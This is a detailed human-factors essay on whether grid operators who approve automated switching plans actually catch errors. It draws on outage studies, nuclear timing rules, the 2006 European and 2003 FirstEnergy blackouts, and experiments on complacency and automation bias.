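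The utilities estimated what would have happened without the technology and compared this with the actual outages:

| Measure | Switching | Estimated without the technology | Actual | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers interrupted | Approved | 230,388 | 148,917 | 35% |
| Customers interrupted | Automatic | 231,799 | 104,781 | 55% |
| Customer minutes | Approved | 15.0 million | 7.9 million | 47% |
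| Customer minutes | Automatic | 20.7 million | 9.8 million | 53% |

Automatic switching reduces the number of customers interrupted by 20 percentage points more than operator-approved switching does, but it reduces customer minutes of interruption by only six points more. The main reason is that American utilities count an interruption only if it lasts at least five minutes. The number of customers interrupted therefore leaves out anyone whose power returns after one minute, and it counts a six-minute outage the same as one that lasts all night.

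Suppose each section of feeder A has 1,000 customers and the repair on section 2 takes two hours. Without automation, a crew needs an hour to resupply sections 1 and 3 by hand.

| When sections 1 and 3 get power back | Customers interrupted | Customer minutes |
|---|---|---|
| After 60 minutes, by hand | 3,000 | 240,000 |
| After 6 minutes, with approval | 3,000 (no reduction) | 132,000 (down 45%) |
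| After 1 minute, automatically | 1,000 (down 67%) | 120,000 (down 50%) |

The five minutes between the last two rows change the utility's statistics a lot but the total time without power only a little. If the operator approved the plan soon enough to restore supply after four minutes, the figures would match those for automatic action. The real operators presumably often did this, or they could not have reduced the number of interrupted customers by 35%. In European countries that count interruptions from three minutes, they would have had less time to restore supply before an interruption counted.

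The study is weak evidence about the effect of approval, because operator-approved and automatic switching took place at different utilities. Only CenterPoint Energy, in Houston, required approval throughout. NSTAR, in Massachusetts, moved from approval to automatic restoration during the project, and the other three utilities used full automation. The utilities also chose their feeders differently. Pepco Holdings, for example, started with its worst-performing ones.

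Dividing the study's estimated customer minutes by its estimated number of customers gives 65 minutes per customer for approved switching and 89 for automatic switching. The automated feeders would therefore have had longer outages even without the new technology.

The type of outage could also explain the pattern. Across both kinds of switching, the technology reduced the number of customers interrupted by 37% when a whole feeder lost power and by 55% when only part of it did. The reductions in customer minutes were almost equal, at 51% and 50%. These differences closely resemble those between approved and automatic switching. If more of the approved events involved whole feeders, the type of outage would account for some of the apparent disadvantage of approval. The study does not break down the results by outage type and switching type together.

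If approved switching had also cut customer minutes by 53%, it would have saved a further 3.7 minutes per customer. That is a plausible size for an approval delay, but differences between the feeders could easily account for it too.

All the reductions also depend on the utilities' estimates of what would have happened otherwise, and the study's totals are inconsistent. Its summary gives a saving of 38 million customer minutes, which is more than the 35.8 million that would have been lost in the same kind of events without any technology, according to its detailed tables. The summary must cover more outages than the tables or use a different estimate. The percentages come from the tables, which imply a saving of about 18 million customer minutes.

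The study also does not report how many wrong plans the operators rejected, so it can suggest the drawbacks of requiring approval but not how many errors approval prevents. CenterPoint planned to automate fully once it had more experience with the accuracy and reliability of its equipment, so it kept approval in the meantime.

Newer figures that separate operator-approved restoration from automatic restoration are hard to find. T&D World's *Real-Time Grid Automation Vs. Power Interruptions* reports that Pacific Gas & Electric has installed restoration technology on about 30% of its circuits. According to PAC World's *Protection Virtual Protection Systems*, an automatic sequence takes less than a minute, while manual switching takes hours. That comparison exaggerates the delay caused by approval, because an operator who approves a finished plan can operate the switches remotely.

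Nexant's *ICE Calculator Case Study Details* (2015) reports that grid automation in Chattanooga, Tennessee, saved customers $26.8 million a year in outage costs, against an investment of $5.6 million a year. That figure compares the whole scheme with the old grid, and most of the savings might have remained even if operators had to approve the switching plans. Some utilities are still checking whether such plans are correct. DISTRIBUTECH's *Pioneering ADMS-FLISR Validation*, a conference session, describes one that compares the software's fault locations with records of actual faults and tests the isolation steps as advice before moving on to restoration. Such a trial could also record how long operators take to check each plan, at little extra cost.

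### How much time other industries allow

Nuclear plant designers face a similar choice between an operator and an automatic system, and they have written rules for it. In the United States, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) set the times that a design had to allow before engineers could count on an operator in the safety analysis. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) lists these times, which depend on how often engineers expect the event to occur. In the table, n is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch.

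| Expected frequency of the event | Time to diagnose | Time to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years of reactor operation | 5 minutes | 1 + n minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + n minutes | 14 minutes |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 minutes | 5 + n minutes | 26 minutes |

The times are based on simulator measurements from 1984 and use the 95% level rather than the average, so they allow for slow crews. The 1984 edition of the standard was for early design. According to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, it gave engineers simple, deliberately cautious rules for choosing between operator action and automatic protection. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers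 methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limit for each manual action.

British rules are stricter. ONR expects automatic systems to deal with any fault that needs a response within about 30 minutes. The period is meant to make designers install large enough automatic systems, and ONR's guide acknowledges that it was not derived from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. ONR reasons that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand what has happened. ONR counts the time from when the plant alerts the operator, while Western European regulators as a group count it from the event itself. International guidance suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

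Lee and colleagues, who work for a South Korean engineering company, regard 30 minutes as too cautious for common events. For a break in a pipe that draws cooling water from the reactor circuit, South Korean safety analyses assumed that operators would act after 30 minutes. American regulators had accepted ten minutes for the plant on which the South Korean design was based, and the American standard gives seven or 14 minutes, depending on how often engineers expect such a break. The example shows how much these periods depend on judgement, although a company that designs plants benefits from shorter assumed times.

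ONR accepts much shorter times in some cases. For example, it accepts that a crane driver can respond to an alarm in less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, the signal is clear and the right response is always to stop. A switching proposal seldom meets these conditions, because the approver has to decide whether the plan is right.

In a 1982 estimate described in NRC's *Item B-17*, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that trained operators fail about once in 100 attempts in the stressful period just after an accident begins, and once in 1,000 when they have more time. They assumed one failure in 10,000 for automatic safety controls. The staff had not measured these rates and described the uncertainties as very large. The figure for automatic controls also refers to nuclear safety equipment, so it is weak evidence about software that proposes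 switching. The commission closed the issue in 2000 without a new requirement because it judged that better training and procedures had dealt with it.

NRC inspectors also look at changes that replace automatic actions with manual ones, which the commission's guidance gives as an example of a change that can call for a human-factors review. A grid operator who adds an approval step to a previously automatic scheme is making a similar change and would have reason to recheck the timing.

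Chemical plants and refineries generally use shorter periods. Engineers there commonly count on an operator's response to an alarm only if she has at least ten minutes to act from the control room, or longer if someone has to go out to the equipment. Even then, they usually assume that the response fails at least one time in ten, because the operator may miss the alarm among others or misread the problem.

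These periods do not apply directly to the grid. A nuclear operator has to diagnose the fault from alarms and find the right procedure, whereas an approver starts with a finished proposal and should need less time to understand it. But to catch a wrong proposal, she has to do part of the diagnosis herself.

For the overloaded line in the previous section, opening a busbar coupler leaves eight and a half minutes, while changing the output of power plants leaves three. The shortest total in the American standard, seven minutes, would fit within the eight and a half if the software were quick, but not within the three. Grid operators do sometimes decide within three minutes, but the nuclear rules suggest that a designer should not count on a careful check in that time without measuring it.

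### Switching without a calculation on 4 November 2006

A decision made within about two minutes set off one of Europe's largest grid disturbances. As in the Iberian blackout, no software proposed the action, so the case shows how people decide under time pressure rather than how they respond to a software recommendation. The account below follows the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of transmission operators in continental Europe. The investigators came from those operators and relied on information the companies supplied.

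A shipyard in northern Germany wanted to move a cruise ship down the river Ems, under a double-circuit 380-kilovolt line. The transmission operator E.ON Netz agreed to switch the line off at 01:00 on 5 November, and the neighbouring operators, TenneT and RWE TSO, checked the plan. The shipyard then asked to move the passage three hours earlier. E.ON Netz provisionally agreed on 3 November but did not tell its neighbours until 19:00 on 4 November, too late to reduce power exports to the Netherlands as planned. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006) criticised the late notice and the lack of preparation for the new time.

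At about 21:30, TenneT and RWE TSO confirmed that their own grids would be secure and agreed to the switching. E.ON Netz staff judged from experience, without a calculation, that their grid would still meet the N-1 rule. The neighbours' approval could not make up for the missing calculation. RWE TSO's calculation, for example, did not include possible failures inside the E.ON Netz grid.

E.ON Netz switched off the two circuits at 21:38 and 21:39. The flow on another line, from Landesbergen to Wehrendorf, rose by more than 600 megawatts. Relays were set to disconnect this line at 3,000 amperes at the E.ON Netz end, but at 2,100 at the RWE TSO end. E.ON Netz said its dispatchers did not know the lower figure. RWE TSO replied that it had supplied the settings in 2003 and had mentioned them again by telephone that evening.

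Shortly after 22:05, the current passed RWE TSO's warning level of 1,795 amperes. RWE TSO telephoned at 22:08 to ask for urgent action. Power plants could no longer change their output quickly enough, and E.ON Netz's rules also required dispatchers to try switching first. The dispatchers decided to connect two busbars at Landesbergen, expecting this to lower the current by about 80 amperes. They made no power-flow calculation and, because of the rush, did not consult RWE TSO.

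They connected the busbars at 22:10:11, and the line disconnected two seconds later. Investigators found by simulation that the action had raised the current by 67 amperes. Other lines overloaded in turn, and by 22:10:29 the European grid had split into three parts. The western part lost about 9,000 megawatts of imports, and more than 15 million households lost power. Operators reconnected the three parts within 38 minutes.

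The investigators blamed the grid's breach of the N-1 rule and poor coordination between the companies. They did not count the hurried switching as a cause, because the grid was already in breach. Their simulation supports this view, since losing either of two other lines after 21:39 would also have disconnected the line to Wehrendorf. Even so, the hurried switching had the opposite effect to the one the operators wanted. A power-flow calculation would have shown them which way the current would change, but E.ON Netz had no program in its control room that automatically checked for dangerous failures.

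The dispatchers relied on experience instead of a calculation at both 21:30 and 22:08, but they were short of time only at 22:08. From 21:39, they had almost half an hour to check the grid and ask power plants to change their output. They did neither because they saw no immediate need.

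## Why people approve without checking

The best-tested explanation for why trained people fail to check is that when they have several tasks, the tasks compete for attention, and people spend less effort on the one that seldom goes wrong. A shortage of time does not fully explain it, because E.ON Netz's dispatchers had almost half an hour to make the calculation they skipped.

### Checking competes with other work

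The first experimental evidence came from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty non-pilots took part in two experiments on a simple flight simulator, with four 30-minute sessions. In the multiple-task experiment, they steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to notice themselves.

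For some participants, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout, either high or low. For the others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. Later reviews usually give the two levels as 14 and 9 out of every 16 malfunctions.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people using automation with varying reliability. The detection rates usually quoted are 33% for constant reliability and 82% for varying reliability. When participants watched the gauges without any automation, they found more than 70% of the malfunctions, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017).

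In the other experiment, participants had nothing to do except watch the gauges and the routine. They detected the routine's failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. In these experiments, automation therefore made people inattentive only when they also had other tasks.

The constant routine had this effect even for participants whose routine missed almost half the malfunctions. People with a constant routine may have stopped checking because it always behaved the same way, whereas people whose routine kept getting better and worse had a reason to keep looking.

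Poor checking did not always make the overall result worse than manual monitoring. If people noticed a third of the malfunctions that either routine missed, the better routine and its inattentive supervisor together caught about 92% of malfunctions, compared with about 70% when people worked by hand. With the poorer routine, the combined figure was about 71%, so the automation brought almost no benefit. To find out whether approvers add anything, a utility has to measure what they catch separately from what the software gets right.

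The experiment applies only partly to an approval step, because its participants had to notice a fault without a prompt, while an approver knows when to check. But the prompt draws her attention to the proposal, and the evidence that it is wrong may be on another screen. To check the proposal for feeder A, she would have to look up the load on feeder B and the list of crews while the telephone rang. Gouraud and colleagues cite several studies in which operators looked at the underlying information less often when automation did the work than when they did it by hand.

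### How uneventful approvals reduce checking

When an operator skips a check, usually nothing goes wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and built a model in which this experience makes the operator more likely to skip the next check. In the model, complacency and automation bias overlap, and both result from the same shift in attention.

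Approving without checking starts with a person's tendency to rely on automation. That tendency depends on the automation, including how reliable and consistent it is, and on the person, including her attitude to technology and her confidence in her own ability. How far she acts on it depends on the situation, and she is more likely to do so when she is tired, has a heavy workload or has competing tasks.

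Next, the operator's attention changes. When approving a plan for feeder A, she may not open the load display for feeder B, or she may open it and look at the number without taking it in. In both cases her understanding of the situation, which psychologists call situation awareness, becomes incomplete.

If an operator approves a switching plan without checking it and the plan is right, power returns to the feeder and nobody notices that she did not check. If the plan is wrong, she makes a commission error by approving it. If the software has failed to raise an alarm, she makes an omission error by missing the problem.

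The outcome of each approval affects how likely an operator is to check the next plan. Each uneventful approval makes the check seem unnecessary, and skipping it saves time immediately. A visible failure makes her more careful, at least for a while. Suppose one plan in 200 is wrong. An operator who approves 100 plans without checking has a 61% chance of meeting no wrong plan (0.995 to the power of 100), so the habit would seem safe to most operators who took it up.

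On a transmission grid, operators may get no sign that a plan they approved was wrong. An operator can approve an action that breaks the N-1 rule, see the congestion disappear and, if no other element fails, conclude that the software was right.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training or instructions did not prevent automation bias. This is less surprising if the loop works as they describe, because people who practice with software that is nearly always right also learn that they can usually skip checking without consequence. A later section deals separately with training that shows people actual failures.

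The model organises earlier experimental results, so its agreement with them does not test it. The experts in those studies also worked mostly in aviation and other fields outside the grid. The 1993 experiment directly supports the attention shift. The loop is plausible, but testing it would require following the same operators over months of uneventful approvals.

### Rare errors and wandering attention

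Even without competing work, people find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never happens. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge (1983) wrote in *Ironies of Automation* that even highly motivated people cannot watch a quiet display effectively for more than about half an hour. Making operators write down the readings, a classic way of forcing them to look, does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

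In the 1993 experiment, people with only one task kept detecting failures well, which seems to contradict this. But each session lasted only half an hour, and malfunctions were frequent. A control-room operator who approves ten plans a week from software that gets one plan in 500 wrong would see a wrong plan about once a year.

Gouraud and colleagues describe laboratory work in which people detected signals more often when the signals were more common. They also suggest that mind wandering contributes. In one simulator study, pilots using more automation thought more often about unrelated matters when they were not interacting with the system, although they could have used that time to plan ahead. Gouraud and colleagues leave open whether mind wandering is a cause or a result of complacency.

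An approval prompt interrupts a quiet shift and gives the operator something definite to do, so operators who approve switching plans should have fewer lapses of attention than those who only monitor. But wrong plans are rare, so operators have little chance to learn what one looks like.

### Trust and understanding in railway signalling

Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency is a behavior. An operator can trust software for good reasons and still check it as often as its possible failures require. Trust becomes a problem when the operator expects the software to do more than it can, or trusts it in new conditions because of experience in familiar ones.

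Most experiments on trust in automation have used novices and short laboratory tasks. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) watched railway signallers at work in four British control centres. Automated Route Setting (ARS) chose the trains' routes from the timetable and decided which late train should go first. It did not ask for approval or announce which route it would set. Signallers who expected a bad decision had to set the route themselves before ARS did, or switch it off for that section of track.

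The researchers observed 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of ARS, in 24 sessions of 90 minutes, recording every five seconds what they were doing. On average, signallers spent 48% of their time monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on matters unrelated to signalling, such as conversation. The time spent on unrelated matters ranged from 4% to 66%. Nobody left a workstation for three minutes or more.

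After the observations, the signallers rated 19 statements about ARS. Balfe and colleagues compared the eight who had intervened least with the five who had intervened most, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened less were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and trusted it more. Signallers who found ARS easy to understand spent more of their time on unrelated matters, but ease of understanding was not related to how much they monitored.

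Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding, rather than reliability or competence, was the main difference between the groups. The evidence for understanding is the most consistent, but the groups also differed on one statement about reliability, "I can rely on ARS to function as it is supposed to". All the signallers used the same system, so the study could compare only their opinions of its reliability, not the effect of changing the reliability itself.

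The sample is also small for the number of comparisons. Testing 19 statements against three activities gives 57 comparisons, and about three of those would look significant by chance. The researchers found nine. One signaller, observed at the same workstation on two days when trains ran smoothly, intervened far more on one day than the other, so how often a signaller intervenes is not entirely a fixed habit.

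The study also doesn't show whether the signallers who intervened less were complacent. They rated their own understanding of ARS but took no test of it, and nobody judged whether the interventions were necessary. They may have understood ARS better and known when to leave it alone, or they may have only felt that they understood it and missed decisions they should have changed. Adding an explanation to an approval prompt could likewise help the operator find errors or just make her comfortable with approving.

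Rail signallers all agreed that automatic route setting (ARS) performed well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. Grid operators who see a tool mostly on quiet days would also need to see how it behaves in a storm before they could make that distinction.

### Shared responsibility

People often put less effort into a task when others share responsibility for it, which psychologists call social loafing. An approver may assume that the software has already checked its plan, while the engineers who installed the software may assume that the approver will catch its mistakes. A message such as "N-1 check passed" can lead the approver to check less carefully, just as a colleague's signature can.

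A second approver may therefore add less protection than expected. If one operator working alone would reject 60% of wrong plans, two who checked independently and just as carefully would let only 16% through. But if each checked less carefully because of the other and rejected only 40%, they would let 36% through, almost as many as the 40% that one operator working alone would miss. Their checks also aren't independent if both look at the same misleading display.

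These percentages are invented, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. People who share responsibility can also fail to check when there is no automated advice. In the European disturbance of 2006, three companies agreed to the switching, but none calculated its effect on the grid where it took place.

### Losing the skill to check

Even an operator who is paying full attention may be unable to recognise a wrong plan. Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that automation removes the practice that gives people the skill to supervise it. She was writing mainly about process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits.

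Bainbridge argued that people learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they find this knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it. Classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute. The first operators to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand and can rely on what they learned then. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have this experience.

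Operators also need a current picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reports that those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has been leaving the work to a machine has much less information to go on if she suddenly has to act. An approver on the grid can face this difficulty with every prompt, because she may have been working on another region when the software proposed its plan.

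The decision itself is also hard to check. Companies often install a computer because it can take more factors into account than a person and do so faster. The operator then cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can judge only whether the result seems acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task", because if her judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how she can tell a good result from a bad one.

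Operators can check many switching plans, because checking a plan can be easier than finding one. GridOptions searches through a large number of substation arrangements, but an operator can test any one of them in TenneT's regular simulator. For a plan involving feeder A, she can compare the load on feeder B with its limit in seconds. Checking becomes nearly impossible when she has no separate tool, or when the simulator takes its data from the same faulty source as the software.

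Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies more directly. If software proposes the remedies, operators get fewer chances to learn for themselves which ones work. They may become worse at noticing an odd proposal, even if the company still requires their approval.

Bainbridge supports her argument with a range of earlier studies and does not measure how quickly supervisors lose the ability to catch errors. She writes that operators can keep their skills by working out their own solution before they look at the computer's, but that this takes time. She also cites a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

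### The dispute over complacency

In the 1993 experiment, the researchers measured how many failures people missed and attributed the misses to complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures alone do not show complacency. A person with several displays to watch cannot look at all of them continuously. Even if she divides her time as well as possible, according to how often each display is likely to show a problem and how serious the problem would be, she will miss some failures.

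Suppose the best schedule for a busy operator has her check feeder B's load every five minutes, and a warning sign stays visible for two minutes. If she follows the schedule, she will miss 60% of these signs. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, she is complacent only if she checks less often than the schedule requires. If she checks more often, she is too sceptical and takes time away from other tasks, even though she catches more of these faults.

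*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this standard to data from an earlier flight-simulation experiment. The model calculates how efficient each way of dividing attention is, and its best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently than the others did, as one would expect if they were complacent. But they became more efficient over time, whereas people in Parasuraman and Manzey's loop should become less so. The paper concludes that their poor performance does not fit complacency. They may instead have been slow to learn how to divide their attention.

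Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, went further and rejected the concept as it stood. They argued that "complacency" replaces one label with another when it should break a large idea down into things researchers can measure. They also considered it impossible to refute and too easy to extend beyond the situations it was meant to cover. In the case of feeder A, an investigator might say that an operator approved a wrong plan because she was complacent, and then cite the approval as evidence of her complacency. *The danger of losing situation awareness* (2015) repeats this charge of circularity against the 2010 model, and cites a warning about such models that the psychologist John Flach gave 15 years before that model appeared.

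Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that researchers describe what people do and spend less effort inferring their states of mind. In later work, they question whether departures from the expected way of working are faults. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that systems work largely because people adapt to conditions designers did not foresee. The TenneT operators who skipped the substation drawing when they already knew the switching plan had adapted in this way.

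Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that the critics had ignored a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure situation awareness, mental workload and trust through behaviour, physiological signals and people's own ratings, that all three can be distinguished from performance, and that claims about them are falsifiable. This is a good answer for those three concepts but a less complete one for complacency, which was the critics' main example.

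The 1993 study found that when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people missed more of its failures if they had other tasks than if monitoring was their only task. Complacency is therefore more than a label, because it helps predict when people will miss failures. But the study did not calculate how often participants should have checked the automation, so it cannot show whether they checked too little and does not answer Moray and Inagaki's objection.

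The dispute affects what a designer should measure and what to do about it. A usable standard lists the evidence an approver has to look at before answering, which "Operators must avoid complacency" does not do. For feeder A, this evidence might be an independent sign of the fault's location, the load on feeder B and the list of crews. A utility can then count how often operators look at all three, without judging their state of mind.

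The designer also has to ask whether a sensible operator would meet that standard. If an operator has 40 seconds, three telephone calls to handle and a tool that errs once in 500 plans, skipping some checks may be the best use of her time. Blaming her attitude would then not help, because the next operator would face the same choice. The designer would have to reduce the operator's other work, make the check quicker or stop relying on approval to catch errors.

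### The silent alarms at FirstEnergy

On 14 August 2003, control-room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, lost their alarms without knowing it. The blackout that followed cut power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada, according to The Register (2004). The account below comes from the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of April 2004.

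| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and soon afterwards the alarm software stalls |
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line disconnects and recloses automatically |
| 14:32 | AEP, a neighbouring utility, telephones about the line, but FirstEnergy has no alarm or log entry for it |
| 14:41 | The main server for the alarms fails, and the system pages FirstEnergy's IT staff |
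| 14:54 | The backup server fails, and the system pages them again |
| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server and believe that all its programs are working |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line touches a tree and disconnects |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line disconnects for good |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the IT staff that the alarms are not working |

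This was an omission error, so an approval prompt would not have helped.

Several facts are consistent with complacency. The rest of the control system continued to collect valid data, so operators could have found the disconnected lines by searching their displays. Some paper charts on the control-room wall showed flat lines while the servers were down, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. The long absence of alarms was also a clue. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation that sets North American reliability standards, calls the operators "complicit in this deficiency" because they did not recognise the failure for more than 90 minutes.

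The response to AEP's call fits automation bias better. The operator had a report from a person and an empty alarm log, and he dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Looking at the breakers might not have changed his mind, because the line had already reclosed and would have appeared normal. To discover the problem, he would have had to ask why the log had no record of the line disconnecting. Finding the problem would have been easier after 15:05, because the Harding-Chamberlin line stayed disconnected.

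Showing that the operators were complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard would require knowing where they looked and how often they should have looked. FirstEnergy had given them little guidance on this. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's earlier report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, lists the lack of procedures for keeping operators aware of the condition of their monitoring tools among the causes. Checking every display by hand would also have been slow. While both servers were down, a screen that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds.

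Twenty years before FirstEnergy's alarm system failed, Bainbridge asked who would notice when an alarm system stopped working. FirstEnergy had no alarm for that failure, although the alarm software had failed before. The IT staff received automatic pages but did not tell the control room, and after the restart they did not ask the operators whether the alarms had returned.

Complacency may explain part of the operators' delay, but the IT staff's failure to warn them mattered regardless of what the operators were paying attention to. The staff would have known at 14:54 that losing both servers meant losing the alarms. A phone call then would have warned the operators 11 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line disconnected and 48 minutes before they reported the problem themselves.

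## Estimating how often approvers catch a wrong recommendation

FirstEnergy's operators had no recommendation to reject. When software does recommend a switching action, the key measure is the detection rate, which is how often the approver rejects a wrong recommendation. It ranged from 25% to 95% in the experiments closest to an approval prompt, in which participants, mostly students, supervised a simulated life-support system. The tests of AI advice with power-grid staff contained no planted errors, so a designer has to estimate the rate from other fields.

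### Pilots who had to consent

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents in which the aircraft's automation proposed actions that required the pilots' consent. The proposals followed from air traffic control instructions, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction's goals were incompatible, and in others the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

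The pilots often missed the conflict and let the action go ahead, especially under time pressure. They were worst at noticing faulty implementation, and they were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

Both kinds of conflict could occur on feeder A. Suppose an operator asks the software to supply section 3 from feeder B and keep feeder B below 300 amperes, when feeder B already carries 280 and section 3 draws 90. She can add the numbers and see that the total, 370, exceeds her limit. Now suppose she approves a plan to restore section 3, and the software also moves some of feeder B's customers to a third feeder to make room. She agreed with the goal but may not have noticed the extra step. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' difficulties to poor feedback from the automation and trouble predicting what it would do. An operator would have the same trouble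 if her prompt read only "Restore section 3?"

This study is the closest match to an approval step in one important respect, because the pilots were professionals doing their own job and their consent was the safeguard. Olson and Sarter extend the warning to any field that relies on operator consent. The pilots also met a conflict in every descent, which should have made them suspicious by the end, whereas a grid operator who sees one wrong plan a year has no such reason for suspicion.

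### A wrong diagnosis in a simulated control room

The most detailed figures come from a simulation that researchers in Berlin used for several experiments. The participant supervises the normally automatic life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve or sensor fails, an alarm comes on, and she has to find the cause and order the right repair. An automated aid offers a diagnosis, which she can check by clicking on tank levels, flow readings and graphs, each visible for ten seconds. She also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears about twice a minute.

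Bahner and colleagues ran two studies of this kind in 2008 in which the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in the other, so the detection rates were 79% and 25%. Such a wide gap between two studies of much the same task is a reason not to rely on any single figure.

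Manzey and colleagues then tested whether the rate depends on how much the aid does. They trained 56 engineering students in a four-and-a-half-hour session, tested their knowledge of the faults and divided them into four groups of 14. The first group worked without an aid. The second received a diagnosis, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions to carry out. In the fourth, the aid carried out the whole repair once the participant approved its plan. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

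The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Six of the 14 participants who received only a diagnosis followed the wrong one, as did seven of the 14 who also received a list of actions and five of the 14 who only had to approve. The detection rates were 57%, 50% and 64%. These groups are too small to rank the three aids. The 95% confidence interval for the approval group's detection rate runs from 35% to 87%.

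Of the 14 people without an aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it was not especially hard, and the aid made people much worse at it than they would have been alone. But the aid helped with the other faults. When its diagnosis was correct, participants who had it ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% of the time for those working by hand. If an aid is wrong once in seven faults, as it was in that part of the experiment, and approvers catch 64% of its errors, about 95% of the repairs will be right. The aid alone would get 86% right, so approval was worth having in this case, even though more than a third of the approvers missed the error.

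The approval group was also the quickest, taking 21 seconds on average to order the correct repair, compared with about 28 in the other two groups with aids, although all three received the same diagnosis. Its members saved some of that time by checking less. For the most complex faults, a full check meant operating the controls to see which of two causes fitted, and the approval group often skipped this. The equivalent on feeder A would be calling the field crew or running a power-flow calculation, which are also the checks that take the most effort.

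### The effect of having seen the aid fail

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 88 engineering students the aid that needed only approval. Half the students saw it make a mistake at the start of the session. Every student then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The table shows how many rejected the wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
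|---|---|---|---|
| Had not seen the aid fail | 16 of 22 (73%) | 19 of 22 (86%) | 35 of 44 (80%) |
| Had seen it fail once | 22 of 22 (100%) | 20 of 22 (91%) | 42 of 44 (95%) |

Seeing the aid fail once cut the share of people who later followed its wrong diagnosis from about 20% to under 5%, which matters for training. People's stated trust in the aid slowly recovered after the failure as it gave correct diagnoses, but they still checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among those who had not seen it fail.

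The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. If each uneventful approval makes the next check less likely, as the attention model predicts, people should have done worse after 20 than after five. Those who had not seen the aid fail did slightly better, though by only three people. The experiment lasted about two hours at most, so it is weak evidence against a habit that might take months to form.

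The two experiments together give a better estimate than either alone. Among people who had not seen the approval aid fail, 14 of 58 followed its first wrong diagnosis, so the detection rate was 76%.

### Not checking, not seeing and not believing

People can approve a wrong plan for different reasons, and a designer who addresses only one will leave the others in place. In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, asked her what she had looked at and what it had shown, and compared her answers with the record of her clicks. The table applies the researchers' three explanations to feeder A on the hot evening when feeder B already carries 340 amperes and cannot take another 90.

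| Explanation | What it would look like on feeder A | Number of the 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | The operator does not open feeder B's load display | 6 |
| Looking without seeing | She opens it, but afterwards remembers a normal load | 4 |
| Discounting | She reads 340 amperes, knows that this is too much, and approves anyway | 1 |

Three of the four people who checked the readings without registering them said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied. The screen had shown a much lower reading. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared. Of the 77 people who rejected the wrong diagnosis, all but four could recall every reading they had checked. The one person who discounted the evidence could not clearly explain why.

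The first experiment supports the same conclusion. Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than when the aid was right, whereas people who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues considered poor understanding an unlikely cause because the participants were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis.

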